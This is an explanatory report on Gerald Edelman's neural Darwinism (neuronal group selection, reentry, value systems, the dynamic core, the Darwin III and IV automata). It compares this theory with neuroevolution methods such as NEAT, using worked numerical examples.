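# Selection across populations of neural networks and neural Darwinism's account of consciousness

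## Two kinds of selection in Edelman's theory of consciousness

Population selection produces artificial neural networks by a process that resembles animal breeding. Engineers score a population of whole networks against each other on a task, then copy, alter or recombine the better ones, usually many times over. Neural Darwinism, a theory of the brain that the American biologist Gerald Edelman first published in 1978 and later extended to consciousness, is also based on selection. Edelman proposed that a brain comes to perceive and act well because some of its many variant circuits gain strength while others lose it. If the two kinds of selection are the same, breeding a network might bring it nearer to what Edelman counted as a conscious brain than ordinary training would.

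Edelman's theory uses the word "selection" in two senses. Evolutionary selection is natural selection among animals, and it works across generations because some animals leave more offspring than others. Somatic selection occurs among variant circuits in one animal's nervous system during that animal's lifetime. Edelman needed both and gave them different roles, so anyone comparing his theory with bred networks has to establish which kind population selection resembles.

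Edelman worked in immunology before he turned to the brain. Seth (2014), in *Darwin's neuroscientist*, remembered him as a Nobel laureate at 43 and a pioneer in several fields of biology. According to McGill University's *Neural Darwinism*, the immune system produces an enormous variety of antibodies at random, rather than being programmed in advance for every microbe it may meet. When an invader arrives, it determines which antibodies the body favours. Edelman thought that brains solve a similar problem in a similar way, by selecting from variety that already exists.

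Edelman's (1993) review of the theory, *Neural Darwinism*, begins with two observations that he thought ruled out the view of the brain as a computer. First, the fine wiring of brains varies between individuals far more than an engineer could tolerate in a machine that had to work reliably, yet each animal ends up behaving in the way typical of its species. Second, the light, sound and pressure that reach a newborn animal have not been sorted into objects and events, so a programme would have no unambiguous input to process. Edelman proposed that the brain builds its categories from the variation in its wiring.

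### The tenets of the theory

Edelman formally called neural Darwinism the theory of neuronal group selection (TNGS). Its unit of selection is the neuronal group, a set of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. A group's borders shift as its synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal each other) grow stronger or weaker, and as the signals reaching it change.

Developmental selection produces the groups in the embryo and for some time after birth. Genes constrain the general plan of a brain region but do not specify each connection. Cells divide, migrate, stick to one another, and extend and retract branches. In some regions large numbers of neurons die, and chance partly determines which ones. The neurons' activity already influences which structures last. The result is a primary repertoire, a large stock of variant groups within each region that differs in detail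 in every individual.

Experiential selection acts on the existing groups of neurons once most of the anatomy is in place. As the animal behaves, some populations of synapses strengthen and others weaken, without major changes to the wiring. The groups selected this way make up the secondary repertoire, and they are more likely than competing groups to respond when similar signals arrive later.

Edelman's theory predicted that neurons form groups, and he thought the theory would fail if they did not. Some of his evidence came from touch maps in the cortex of adult monkeys, where neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring patches of skin. When researchers cut a nerve or repeatedly stimulated the same spot, the borders in the map moved but stayed sharp, no more than one or two cells wide, although the incoming fibres spread over much greater distances. Edelman argued that if single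 neurons had been competing separately, the borders would have turned into a "salt and pepper" scatter. A computer simulation with competing groups reproduced the sharp, moving borders. This shows that competition among groups could explain the borders, but other mechanisms might too.

Reentry, the tenet that links the others, is ongoing, parallel, two-way signalling between separate neuronal groups or brain areas. *Reentry* (Edelman and Gally, 2013) defines it more strictly as a process in which one local population of excitatory neurons stimulates another while receiving stimulation from it. Because the exchange is between populations, an individual neuron does not need a return connection from the particular neuron it excites.

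Suppose one map in the visual cortex responds to outlines and another to motion. A moving ball activates certain groups of neurons in each map at the same time. Connections run both ways between the maps, so the active groups excite each other and the connections between them strengthen. After several encounters, activity in either map's groups tends to trigger activity in the other's. This links the two responses without a third area to compare them. Edelman called two maps connected in this way a "classification couple". He offered reentry, this two-way signalling between maps, as the solution to the binding problem, the puzzle of how the brain forms one percept of an object when different areas process its colour, shape and motion.

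Edelman carefully distinguished reentry from feedback, which engineers might mistake it for. In a feedback loop, a signal carries the difference between the desired and actual output back along a set path to correct the output. Reentry has no desired output or preferred direction, and it runs along many paths at once. The meaning of a reentrant signal depends on the animal's experience. Edelman and Gally acknowledged that other researchers use words such as "recurrent" for the same process, so it is easy to read more or less into a wiring diagram than Edelman would have.

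Recordings from cats support the idea up to a point. Edelman cited experiments in which neurons in the visual cortex fired in step, at about 40 cycles a second, for as long as a moving bar was in view. Similar stimuli also produced matching rhythms in the two hemispheres, and the match disappeared when experimenters cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects them. So reentrant fibres seem to coordinate the firing. But Edelman and Gally also reported that people and animals without an intact callosum are nearly normal, so an animal can lose a great deal of reentry without much visible harm. They gave more weight to the tracts that connect areas within one hemisphere and to the loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain through which most sensory signals reach the cortex.

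### Value systems

In the TNGS, value systems provide the criterion for selection. These inherited circuits signal what is good or bad for the organism and so bias which synapses strengthen. Without such a criterion, experience would strengthen any active synapse, and an animal would reinforce its useless movements as readily as its useful ones. *Biology of consciousness* (Edelman, Gally and Baars, 2011) places value systems in the basal brain and the brain stem, where they send neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how synapses work, widely through the brain.

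One of Edelman's examples of a low-level value is "seeing is better than not seeing". In practice, this means that strong stimulation of the centre of the retina strengthens the synapses that were active just before it. The rule does not specify how to move the eye. An animal, or a simulated creature such as Edelman's Darwin III, makes many eye movements. Some happen to bring a bright object to the centre of view, and the synapses that produced those movements become stronger. Edelman stressed that the signal to strengthen synapses comes from structures inside the creature, not from an outside observer or device that measures error.

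Value systems link the two kinds of selection. An animal inherits the circuits for its basic values from ancestors that survived and bred with them, rather than learning those values itself. Evolutionary selection therefore sets the criterion for somatic selection throughout the animal's life. The values constrain what the animal learns but do not fully determine it. In Darwin III, for example, no two runs produced identical behaviour, though all tended in the directions that the value systems favoured.

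### Reproduction and amplification

In his 1993 review, Edelman wrote that natural selection results from "differential reproduction" and experiential selection from "differential amplification of synaptic populations". A fast antelope leaves more fawns than a slow one, and the fawns inherit its traits. A successful neuronal group, by contrast, stays in place without producing offspring, while its synapses strengthen and it responds more readily the next time.

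Some theorists consider replication the whole difference between evolution and something weaker. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* (Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry, 2008) defines a unit of selection as an entity that can replicate and that has hereditary variation. Organisms qualify, as do lymphocytes (the immune cells that make antibodies) and the strings of ones and zeros evolved by a genetic algorithm. Edelman's neuronal groups do not, since none of his models requires a group to replicate. The parallel with the immune system fails here, because a lymphocyte with a well-fitting antibody multiplies.

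Fernando and colleagues see selection among neuronal groups as a crowd of hill-climbers rather than as evolution. In this analogy, each group is a walker who starts at a random place in a foggy landscape, where height stands for how well the group performs. Each walker takes small steps and keeps those that lead upwards, and the walkers nearest a summit receive more supplies, which in the brain would be synaptic resources. The crowd as a whole does better over time. But a walker cannot leave a duplicate of itself in place before trying a risky step. Copying is an advantage because the original is still there if an altered copy turns out worse. A single group that changes for the worse may lose the good solution it had, unless it has some way of reverting.

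Francis Crick pressed the distinction against Edelman in a 1989 article, "Neural Edelmanism". Fernando, Szathmary and Husbands, in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, later described Edelman's mechanism, along with several others, as "selectionist but not truly Darwinian". *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, a paper on how real evolution might take place among neurons, adds the criticism that the original theory involves only a single round of variation and selection, whereas evolution repeats the cycle many times. Edelman replied to Crick and other critics that they had misunderstood what selection is, and that a process with continual variation and selection in a population deserved the name.

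Much of that disagreement is about the word "Darwinism". Both sides agree that in Edelman's theory, selection strengthens successful circuits without copying them. Fernando and colleagues later simulated a way one layer of neurons might copy the wiring of another, but they presented it as a hypothesis to explore, without empirical confirmation.

### The dynamic core

In Edelman's theory, consciousness arises from the dynamic core, a shifting, integrated pattern of reentrant activity in the cortex and thalamus. Somatic selection alone does not make a brain conscious. Tononi and Edelman introduced the dynamic core by asking what kind of neural process could have the properties of conscious experience, whereas other researchers had mostly looked for the brain areas responsible.

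*On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* lists the fairly definite conditions they arrived at. A neuronal group contributes directly to experience only while it belongs to a cluster of groups that interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. The cluster must become integrated within hundreds of milliseconds. It must also be highly differentiated, meaning that its pattern at any moment is one of a very large number of possible patterns. Neural complexity, a measure from information theory, is high when a network combines specialised parts with integration. The membership of this core changes from moment to moment, so it is not a fixed set of brain areas.

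Integration without differentiation would not be enough for consciousness, as general anaesthesia illustrates. The anaesthetic propofol drives the loops between thalamus and cortex into slow, widely synchronised waves. Edelman and Gally reported the argument that when so much of the brain does the same thing, its areas can no longer make the separate discriminations that make up consciousness. Brain damage helps to locate the core. Edelman and colleagues noted that consciousness can survive the loss of the cerebellum, the hippocampus or even an entire hemisphere, but destroying the intralaminar nuclei, small parts of the thalamus with fibres running to all areas of the cortex, can abolish it permanently.

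The core is meant to explain primary consciousness, which is awareness of a unified present scene, without language or reflection on oneself. On Edelman's view, many animals have it. Humans also have higher-order consciousness, which depends on language and lets them be conscious of being conscious.

Edelman and colleagues sought direct evidence in binocular rivalry. Experimenters show a different image to each eye, and the viewer consciously sees one at a time, switching every few seconds. In a 1999 study, each image flickered at its own frequency so that researchers could trace it in the magnetic signals outside the head. When a viewer was conscious of an image, the signals at its frequency were more coherent between distant parts of the cortex than when the same image was in front of the eye but unseen. The eyes received the same images throughout, so the difference was related to perception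 rather than the stimulus. The experiment did not identify the cause of the coherence, which Edelman and colleagues presumed to be reentry.

They used the word "entail" in a strict sense for the relation between the core and experience. A passage in the University at Buffalo's course notes, *Edelman (2003) quotes* (2009), puts this relation into symbols. C′ is the activity of the dynamic core, and C is the experience that goes with it. C′ causes both the animal's actions and the next state of the core. C causes nothing, and consists of the discriminations that C′ entails, such as red as opposed to green, or warmth as opposed to a smell. Edelman knew that some philosophers called this epiphenomenalism, the view that experience is a by-product with no effects. He replied that C still carries information about C′.

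### What evolution contributed

It follows that evolution cannot have favoured consciousness for its effects, since consciousness has none. Evolution could favour the anatomy that supports the core. In a 1992 book, Edelman described three developments in the ancestry of conscious animals. First, the cortex became strongly linked to the limbic system, which serves emotion and basic needs. Second, a new kind of memory developed from this link, "value-category memory", which stores categories according to their value for the animal. He considered these two necessary for primary consciousness but not sufficient. The third and sufficient development, in the passage quoted in *The Interaction Of Perceptual Categorisation and Value-Category Memory Through Systemic Functional Linguistics* (2019), was a special reentrant circuit between value-category memory and the areas that categorise current perceptions.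 An animal without this circuit could still tell things apart and remember their value, but it could not link present events into a scene.

Edelman made informed guesses about when the change happened. He put it at about 250 million years ago in an interview for Discover's *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?*, and said in a recording for Web of Stories that it might have been 225 million and that he could not be exact. He thought the new circuit benefited an animal by letting it make an enormous number of discriminations. Seth and Baars describe the benefit as a link between current perception and the animal's history of learning under its value systems, and Edelman and colleagues added that such an animal could plan.

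In this theory, evolutionary selection supplied the forebrain anatomy, the reentrant circuit and the value systems. Within that inheritance, somatic selection gives each animal the particular groups and connection strengths that take part in its core. The core operates over fractions of a second. It is open to dispute whether consciousness requires the history of somatic selection or only the reentrant activity. Edelman and colleagues did not restrict consciousness to animals, and they thought the evidence was good enough to consider building a conscious artifact, a device that would explore its surroundings and learn from them under the control of a simulated brain. They did not list breeding the device as a condition, but its brain was to have a dynamic core, a value system and a global workspace (the psychologist Bernard Baars's name for a process that makes a small amount of conscious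 content available across the brain).

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Population selection follows the pattern of evolution, including copying. The biologist John Maynard Smith said that evolution requires multiplication, inheritance and variability, and a few lines of arithmetic can demonstrate all three in a computer.

In a small example, each network has two inputs and one output. Each connection multiplies its input by a weight, which is the connection's strength, so two numbers describe a network. The network should output 3 when only the first input is on, and −1 when only the second is on. The program ranks networks by fitness, which is 10 minus the total error over these two tests. It starts with a population of four random networks: (2, 2), (−1, −1), (0, 3) and (5, 4). The network (2, 2) outputs 2 in both tests, giving errors of 1 and 3, so its total error is 4 and its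 fitness is 6. The network (−1, −1) also scores 6, and the other two score 3 each.

The program discards the two that scored 3 and fills their places from the survivors. It keeps (2, 2) unchanged. It also mutates (2, 2), copying it with small random changes, to get (2.5, 1.8), which has a fitness of 6.7. Mutating (−1, −1) gives (−1.3, −0.9), which scores 5.6, slightly worse than its parent. Recombination takes the first weight from (2, 2) and the second from (−1, −1) to produce (2, −1), which has a fitness of 9. These four make up the second generation. Average fitness has risen from 4.5 to about 6.8, and the best score from 6 to 9. The program repeats the testing, discarding and copying for as many generations as the engineer allows.

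The program ran whole networks, compared their scores, and generated changes at random, without calculating which weight had caused an error.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a large neural network, adjusts a single network. For each weight, it calculates how a slight change would affect the error. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

### Five questions

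Real systems mix these ingredients, and the label "evolutionary" doesn't reliably describe what happens inside them. Answering five questions shows how close a system comes to either of Edelman's two kinds of selection.

1. What varies? In the toy example it is the weights. In other systems it may be the wiring plan, or the settings under which a network trains. In Edelman's brain it is the neuronal groups and their synapses.

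2. Are the variants separate networks or parts of one? The four toy networks are as separate as four animals, whereas neuronal groups share a skull and a body.

3. What judges them? An engineer wrote the fitness score in the example, and the program applies it from outside. A value system is part of the creature whose behaviour it evaluates. Gradient descent changes strengths inside one network, as somatic selection does, but it usually relies on just the sort of externally supplied error measure that Edelman ruled out.

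4. Does success carry on by copying, averaging or strengthening? Evolution and the toy program copy. Some methods average the changes from many variants into a single network, a procedure with no obvious counterpart in either kind of biological selection. Edelman's neuronal groups gain strength where they are.

5. Do the variants signal each other while the system acts? The toy networks could run on four computers in four cities, and their scores would be the same. In the visual simulations that Edelman reviewed, neuronal groups responding to parts of one object fired in step, and when the modellers disrupted the reentrant connections between the groups, that coordination disappeared.

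## Darwin III: selection inside one simulated nervous system

Darwin III is a creature that Edelman and his colleagues simulated on a supercomputer to test whether selection among neuronal groups could produce useful behaviour that nobody had programmed. It learns entirely within one nervous system as it acts, which makes it a good standard for judging networks that engineers breed in populations.

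Edelman called the method synthetic neural modelling. The modeller simulates a nervous system, its body and an unpredictable environment together, then observes how behaviour develops. Edelman thought this had advantages over mathematical analysis alone, because the state of a selective system depends on its history. Perception in his theory also involves many sensory and motor maps at once, and nobody could trace all that activity by hand. His main aim was to test whether the theory was self-consistent. A working model can show that a mechanism can produce a behaviour, but not that real brains use it.

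Darwin III had simpler predecessors. *Synthetic neural modeling* (Reeke, Sporns and Edelman, 1990) describes Darwin I as a model for studying pattern recognition and the general properties of selective systems, and Darwin II as a step towards more neuron-like recognition units. Darwin III could also move, so its actions changed its sensory input.

### The body and the brain

Darwin III stays in one place and has one movable eye and an arm with four joints. The last joint senses touch, and neurons in the joints signal their movement (kinesthesia). Objects of different shapes drift across its visual field. One random number generator chooses and moves the objects, and another drives the initial activity of the nervous system.

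Edelman and Reeke describe an automaton of the same design in their patent, *Categorization automata employing neuronal group selection with reentry*. It has 5,747 simulated neurons of 62 types, with 153,252 connections. That is about 27 connections per neuron, compared with the roughly 4,000 they estimated for the human brain.

The neurons belong to repertoires with different jobs, such as detecting lines or moving the arm. Within a repertoire, connections inside a group typically have strengths between 0.5 and 1.0, and connections between groups about 0.3.

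### How the eye learns to follow an object

The signals that move the eye pass through a layer of cells modelled on the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps direct gaze. This layer maps the visual field, and inhibition between its cells limits it to one object at a time. It connects to four sets of motor cells, which turn the eye right, left, up and down. The program sets the initial strengths of these connections at random.

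Suppose an object appears at the upper left. The cells for that part of the map fire, but at first their connections may happen to favour the motor cells that turn the eye right, which moves the object further from the centre of view. On another occasion, random activity turns the eye up and to the left, which brings the object to the centre. A value repertoire responds weakly to light at the edge of the retina and strongly to light at its centre. Its signal now spreads to the connections between the map and the motor cells, and the recently active ones become stronger. The next time an object appears at the upper left, the eye is more likely to turn towards it.

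By the time the object reaches the centre of view, the cells that started the movement may have stopped firing. Edelman and Reeke therefore gave each connection a simulated "modifying substance", which builds up when the connection is active and then decays. When the value signal arrives, the connections that still have some of the substance are the ones that could have contributed to the movement.

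Leaving out some details, the learning rule is:

change in strength = r × (s − a) × (m − b) × (v − d)

Here r sets the speed of learning, s is the recent activity of the receiving cell, m is the amount of modifying substance at the connection, and v is the value signal. The thresholds are a, b and d. Suppose r is 0.1 and all three thresholds are 0.2. If s is 0.8, m is 0.7 and v is 0.6, the connection gains 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.012. If another connection to the same cell has not been active, its m is 0 and it loses about 0.005. If v is only 0.2, the last factor is zero and neither connection changes.

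The value signal, v, is a single number that reaches a large population of connections. It doesn't specify a correction, as an error signal for eye movements might by indicating that the eye had stopped ten degrees too far to the right. The program bases v on the change in the value response since the previous moment, so the connections strengthen most when the situation has just improved.

### Reaching and sorting

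Reaching is harder because an arm with four joints can bring its hand to the same point in many ways. The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein had asked how a nervous system settles on one. A conventional robot designer might calculate suitable joint angles, but in Darwin III, motor cells generate varied gestures, some spontaneously, and selection favours those that bring the hand near the object.

The value repertoire for reaching receives input from two visual maps, one of the hand and one of objects. The maps overlap, so their activity coincides when the hand is near an object, and the repertoire responds strongly. Its signal strengthens connections that link the positions of the arm and the target to the successful gesture. A simplified model of the cerebellum, a brain structure that helps coordinate movement, learns to suppress unsuitable gestures before they reach the arm.

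In the traces Edelman published of the arm's movements, the tip always started from the same place. Before this experience it went off in many directions, but afterwards its paths led to the target. The eye also learned to jump to objects and follow them.

Darwin III combined vision with touch to sort objects. In the patented version, the arm straightens when it touches an object, and only the shoulder continues to move. The tip traces the object's outline, guided by differences in pressure. One repertoire responds to combinations of visual features such as stripes, while another responds to the arm's movement along a smooth or bumpy edge. When the tracing stops producing anything new, a trigger reactivates the cells in both repertoires that responded during the tracing. If the object is both striped and bumpy, the combined activity sets off a reflex that swats it away.

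Edelman's team gave Darwin III eight trials with each of 55 objects. Its swatting responses divided the objects into two classes, one striped and bumpy and the other smooth or unstriped. Edelman emphasised that no explicit program drove this behaviour.

The design had made that division easier, however. Edelman and Reeke built in the swatting reflex and cells for smooth and bumpy outlines, and they wrote that a designer could choose visual detectors to suit the features likely to matter for sorting. Selection could still tune the response to particular combinations, but it worked with categories close to those the designers had in mind. Tracking and reaching are better evidence for selection, because the connections for the eye began at random and the arm's early movements had no consistent aim.

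When Edelman's team removed the value networks, the automata no longer developed convergent behaviour, so activity and changeable synapses were not enough for Darwin III to learn. The result does not show whether selection among neuronal groups best describes what the value signal does, because any method that learns from a reward would also fail without the reward.

### Darwin IV

Edelman saw two weaknesses in Darwin III. Its designers might have unintentionally arranged the nervous system and the simulated objects to suit each other, even though both included random numbers. The environment was also so simple that he could not readily compare the creature's behaviour with that of laboratory animals.

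In Darwin IV, his team kept the simulated nervous system but gave it a real body and surroundings. A supercomputer ran the simulation and exchanged signals with NOMAD, a wheeled device one metre high with a camera and a "snout" that carried an electromagnet and sensed electrical conductivity. With training, Darwin IV followed a randomly moving light and collected coloured blocks at a home position. After the snout had touched a series of blocks and supplied value signals, Darwin IV could sort them by how much light they reflected, wherever they lay.

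These tasks combined built-in reflexes with learned behaviour. Cutting or interfering with the value circuits abolished the behaviour, as it had in Darwin III. Using a robot removed the concern that the simulated world had been tailored to the system, though the designers still chose the blocks, reflexes and values. Edelman (2007) later described two more robots his group built by the same procedure, Darwin VII and Darwin X.

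### What the designers supplied in place of evolution

Darwin III has no ancestors to inherit from, so its designers specified what Edelman called its "evolutionary" phenotype, which included its body, the general anatomy of its nervous system and its value networks. They based this phenotype on evolutionary and developmental steps that might have led to such a creature, but they did not simulate those steps. They used random draws in place of some of the variation that development produces in an embryo.

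Edelman and Reeke wrote that their method allowed natural selection "to be imitated in a machine". In this report's terms, the machine carried out somatic selection. Automata did not compete with one another, and none left offspring because it had tracked or reached well.

This division of labour limits what we can learn about evolution from Darwin III. The simulation shows that certain values and a certain anatomy can guide learning within one simulated lifetime, but it does not show how evolution might find them. An engineer could try to address this question with population selection, for example by breeding automata with different value networks and keeping those that learned best. Breeding would then replace work that Edelman's team did by hand, while somatic selection continued inside each automaton.

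### Comparing Darwin III with bred networks

In Darwin III, the connection strengths vary, and with them the responses of neuronal groups. Francis Crick argued that Edelman's theory was really about selecting synapses, which he thought was true of almost any theory of neural networks. His objection has some force because the learning rule changes one connection at a time. Edelman and Reeke also described groups as collections of cells with no separate existence. They had a practical reason for working with groups, because individual cells could fail or change membership without disrupting the whole system. Fernando and colleagues suggest a partial answer to Crick, which is that it makes sense to speak of selection among groups once they have become stable.

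The variants in Darwin III are parts of one network, and they share an eye and an arm. Edelman and Reeke's program could save a trained network for later use, which no animal can do with its brain, but the learning did not depend on copies.

Value circuits guide selection in Darwin III, but the designers chose what those circuits respond to, just as an engineer chooses a fitness score. Unlike a fitness score, the value signal arrives while Darwin III is behaving and alters the connections that may have helped. In one type of value scheme in the patent, the program can calculate value from a feature of the environment, such as the distance between hand and object. In that case, there is little difference between an internal value and an external score.

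**How does success carry on?** Useful connections become stronger where they are. Fernando and colleagues use an equation by the population geneticist George Price to explain in what sense this counts as selection:

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Each variant has a trait value zᵢ and grows or shrinks by a factor wᵢ. The average growth factor is w̄, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait value. The covariance, cov, is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to grow more. The final term is an average that accounts for changes in the variants themselves, such as mutations.

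For example, one connection in Darwin III might help to turn the eye towards an object, giving it a trait value of 1, while an equally strong connection turns the eye away, giving it a trait value of 0. Their average trait value is 0.5. If learning multiplies the first connection's strength by 1.5 and the second's by 0.5, the average weighted by strength rises to 0.75. The equation gives the same rise of 0.25, because the covariance is 0.25, the average growth factor is 1 and the final term is zero.

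The calculation would be the same if 1.5 and 0.5 were the average numbers of offspring of two kinds of animal. Price's equation applies to both strengthening and reproduction, which is why Fernando and colleagues accept that Edelman's theory involves selection. But the equation does not answer their objection that neuronal groups are never copied. It does not specify how to produce the next set of variants, so it cannot be used to show that strengthening searches for solutions as effectively as copying does.

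The variants in Darwin III signal each other during behaviour through reentrant connections, which link the visual repertoire to the one that responds to the arm's tracing movements. The swatting response depends on activity in both repertoires. In his 1993 review, Edelman presents this as perceptual categorisation. He does not claim there that Darwin III is conscious, and he refers readers to his books for his account of consciousness.

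## NEAT: evolving the weights and wiring of small networks

Neuroevolution uses evolutionary algorithms to create artificial neural networks. Edelman's team designed the anatomy of Darwin III by hand and let learning set its connection strengths. In neuroevolution, evolution can produce both the wiring and the connection strengths, and the finished networks need not learn while they run. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced a well-known neuroevolution method called NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT). A network's topology is the arrangement of its nodes (simulated neurons) and the connections between them.

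*Evolving Artificial Neural Networks* (Yao, 1999) reviewed systems that evolved weights, architectures, learning rules and even the choice of inputs. Before NEAT, most engineers fixed the wiring, usually with one layer of hidden nodes between the inputs and outputs, and evolved only the weights. Evolving the wiring as well was difficult. Dasgupta and McGregor encoded it as a string of bits, but the string's length grew with the square of the number of nodes. Angeline and colleagues gave up crossing networks and relied on mutation alone. Gruau evolved programs that grew a network from a single cell by repeated division, and argued that this saved people from choosing the wiring by trial and error. Then Enforced Subpopulations (ESP), a method with fixed wiring, solved his hardest test problem five times faster, so it was unclear whether evolving the wiring was worth the effort.

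### Genes and historical markings

A NEAT genome is a list of genes. Node genes list the network's inputs, outputs and hidden nodes. Each connection gene records where a connection starts and ends, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number, which marks when that connection first appeared in the population.

Most mutations change only the weights. In a population of 150, Stanley and Miikkulainen set the chance of adding a connection at 5% and the chance of adding a node at 3%. A new connection joins two unconnected nodes and starts with a random weight. To add a node, the program switches off an existing connection and replaces it with two new ones that run through the node. The connection into the node has a weight of 1, and the connection out of it has the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly at first.

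Crossing networks is harder than mutating them. Suppose two networks each have three hidden nodes that do jobs A, B and C, but one genome lists them in the order A, B, C and the other C, B, A. The networks behave identically. If a child takes its first node from the second parent and the rest from the first, it gets C, B, C and cannot do job A. Three hidden nodes can be listed in six orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. If the parents also differ in size and wiring, genes in the same position may have unrelated functions.

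NEAT solves this by tracking ancestry. Whenever a mutation creates a connection gene, the program gives it the next number from a counter shared by the whole population. Children inherit these numbers unchanged, so two genes with the same number represent the same connection, even if their weights differ. If the same structural mutation happens twice in one generation, the program gives both copies the same number.

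### Crossing two small genomes

Suppose networks A and B each have two inputs (nodes 1 and 2), a constant input (node 3) and an output (node 4). In their common ancestor, a mutation inserted node 5 between node 2 and the output. A later gained a link from node 1 to node 5, and B gained a link from the output back to itself.

| Innovation number | Connection | Weight in A | Weight in B | Weight in child |
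|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 → 4 (off) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 → 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 → 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 → 4 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 1 → 5 | 0.4 | none | none |
| 7 | 4 → 4 | none | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose B has the higher fitness. The program lines up the genes by number and finds that the first five match. It copies each of these from a randomly chosen parent. It takes unmatched genes only from the fitter parent, so the child gets B's loop but not A's extra link. Gene 2 is off in both parents and has a 75% chance of staying off in the child.

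The child has B's wiring and a mixture of both parents' weights. Whenever one parent is fitter, the child inherits that parent's wiring, except that a disabled gene occasionally switches back on. If A and B had been equally fit, the program would also have chosen the unmatched genes at random, and the child could have had both the extra link and the loop.

### Species and shared fitness

A new node or link usually lowers a network's fitness at first, because evolution has not yet adjusted its weights. In open competition it would probably disappear within a generation, even if it could have become useful. NEAT therefore divides the population into species, so that networks compete mainly with others of similar design. The program measures the distance between two genomes as

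δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

E and D count the genes in either genome that have no match in the other. Excess genes (E) have numbers beyond the end of the other genome's range, and disjoint genes (D) have numbers within it. W̄ is the average difference between the weights of matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger genome, although it can be set to 1 if both genomes have fewer than 20 genes. In most of the experiments, c₁ and c₂ were 1 and c₃ was 0.4.

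In the example, gene 7 is excess and gene 6 is disjoint. The five matching weights differ by 0.4, 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, an average of 0.4. With N set to 1, the distance is 1 + 1 + (0.4 × 0.4), or 2.16. The usual threshold was 3.0, so B is close enough to join a species represented by A.

The program then shares fitness within each species by dividing each network's score by the number of members in its species. It allots offspring to each species in proportion to the total of these adjusted scores. Suppose one species has ten networks of an old design that score 8 each, and another has three networks of a new design that score 5 each. In proportion to raw scores, the old design would get about 11 of the 13 places in the next generation and the new one 2. With sharing, the species' totals are 8 and 5, so the old design gets 8 places and the new one grows from 3 to 5, even though its networks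 still perform worse.

This protection lets NEAT start with the simplest possible networks, in which every input connects directly to the output, with no hidden nodes. Small networks have few weights to search. Mutations add structure over the generations, and new structure tends to last if the networks that have it score well.

### The experiments of 2002

Stanley and Miikkulainen first tested whether NEAT would add hidden nodes when a task required them. They used the XOR task, in which a network should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. This requires at least one hidden node. NEAT succeeded in all 100 runs, after evaluating 4,755 networks on average. It found the smallest solution, with one hidden node, in 22 runs. The average solution had 2.35 hidden nodes.

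They then compared NEAT with other methods on double pole balancing. A simulated cart on a short track carries two hinged poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. The network pushes the cart left or right to keep both poles up. In the easier version, it receives the positions and speeds of the cart and poles. In the harder version, it receives only the positions, so it has to infer how the poles are moving.

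| Method | What evolves | Evaluations with speeds | Evaluations without speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | weights, by mutation alone | 307,200 | not reported |
| Conventional neuroevolution | weights, with mating | 80,000 | not reported |
| SANE | single neurons in a fixed layout | 12,600 | not reported |
| ESP | single neurons, with a population for each position | 3,800 | 169,466 |
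| Cellular Encoding (Gruau's method) | weights and wiring | not comparable | 840,000 |
| NEAT | weights and wiring | 3,600 | 33,184 |

NEAT's lead over ESP in the easier version was not statistically significant, but its networks were smaller, with at most four hidden nodes against ESP's ten. In the harder version, NEAT needed about a fifth as many evaluations as ESP, mostly because ESP got stuck and restarted about four times per solution. Without the restarts, the two methods worked at similar rates. The figures for the other methods came from earlier publications that did not report how much their runs varied, so the significance tests assumed that they varied about as much as NEAT's.

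Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT and repeated the easier task. When they replaced growth with a fixed layer of ten hidden nodes, the method failed in 80% of runs and averaged 30,239 evaluations in the rest. When they started with random wiring instead of minimal networks, it needed 23,033 evaluations and failed in 5% of runs. Without mating, it needed 5,557 evaluations and never failed. Mating therefore helped, but less than the other features.

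The version without species needed 25,600 evaluations and failed in 25% of runs. It had to start with random wiring, because new structures would not otherwise have survived, so it is fairer to compare it with the random-start version than with full NEAT. By that comparison, species reduced failures from 25% to 5% but saved only about a tenth of the evaluations. Growth was important to NEAT but not essential to the task, since ESP solved it with ten hidden nodes about as quickly as full NEAT.

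### Why a recurrent link is not reentry

In the harder pole task, NEAT evolved recurrent links, which carry a node's output back to itself or to an earlier node. Every solution had a loop on its output node, and in 90% of them the loop was excitatory, which helped keep the network's actions continuous over time.

One solution had a loop on its only hidden node. The node responds to the difference between the poles' angles, and the loop feeds some of its earlier activity back into it. If the poles were 3 degrees apart a moment ago and are 4 degrees apart now, they are moving apart. The network can use that change to control the cart without calculating the speed of either pole.

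These loops give the network a short memory. They are not reentry in Edelman and Gally's sense, because a loop from one node to itself has a single path and no second population of neurons. NEAT's solutions to the harder task had at most two hidden nodes, too few to form separate groups.

A much larger NEAT network could in principle evolve links in both directions between two clusters of nodes, and its wiring diagram might then look reentrant. But in Edelman's theory the meaning of a reentrant signal depends on experience, whereas a standard NEAT network's weights result from selection on its ancestors' scores and stay fixed while it runs, so its own experience can't change the effect of a signal. Some engineers exclude loops altogether. In *Towards Obstacle-Avoiding Control of Planar Snake Robots Exploring Neuro-Evolution of Augmenting Topologies* (2025), every genome encodes a feedforward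 network, in which signals travel only from input to output.

### NEAT and the two kinds of selection

NEAT varies both the weights and the wiring, and each variant is a separate network. The variants in ESP are less clearly separate, because it breeds single neurons and assembles them into a network for testing. But ESP keeps a separate population for each position, so neurons competing for the same position do not work together in one network.

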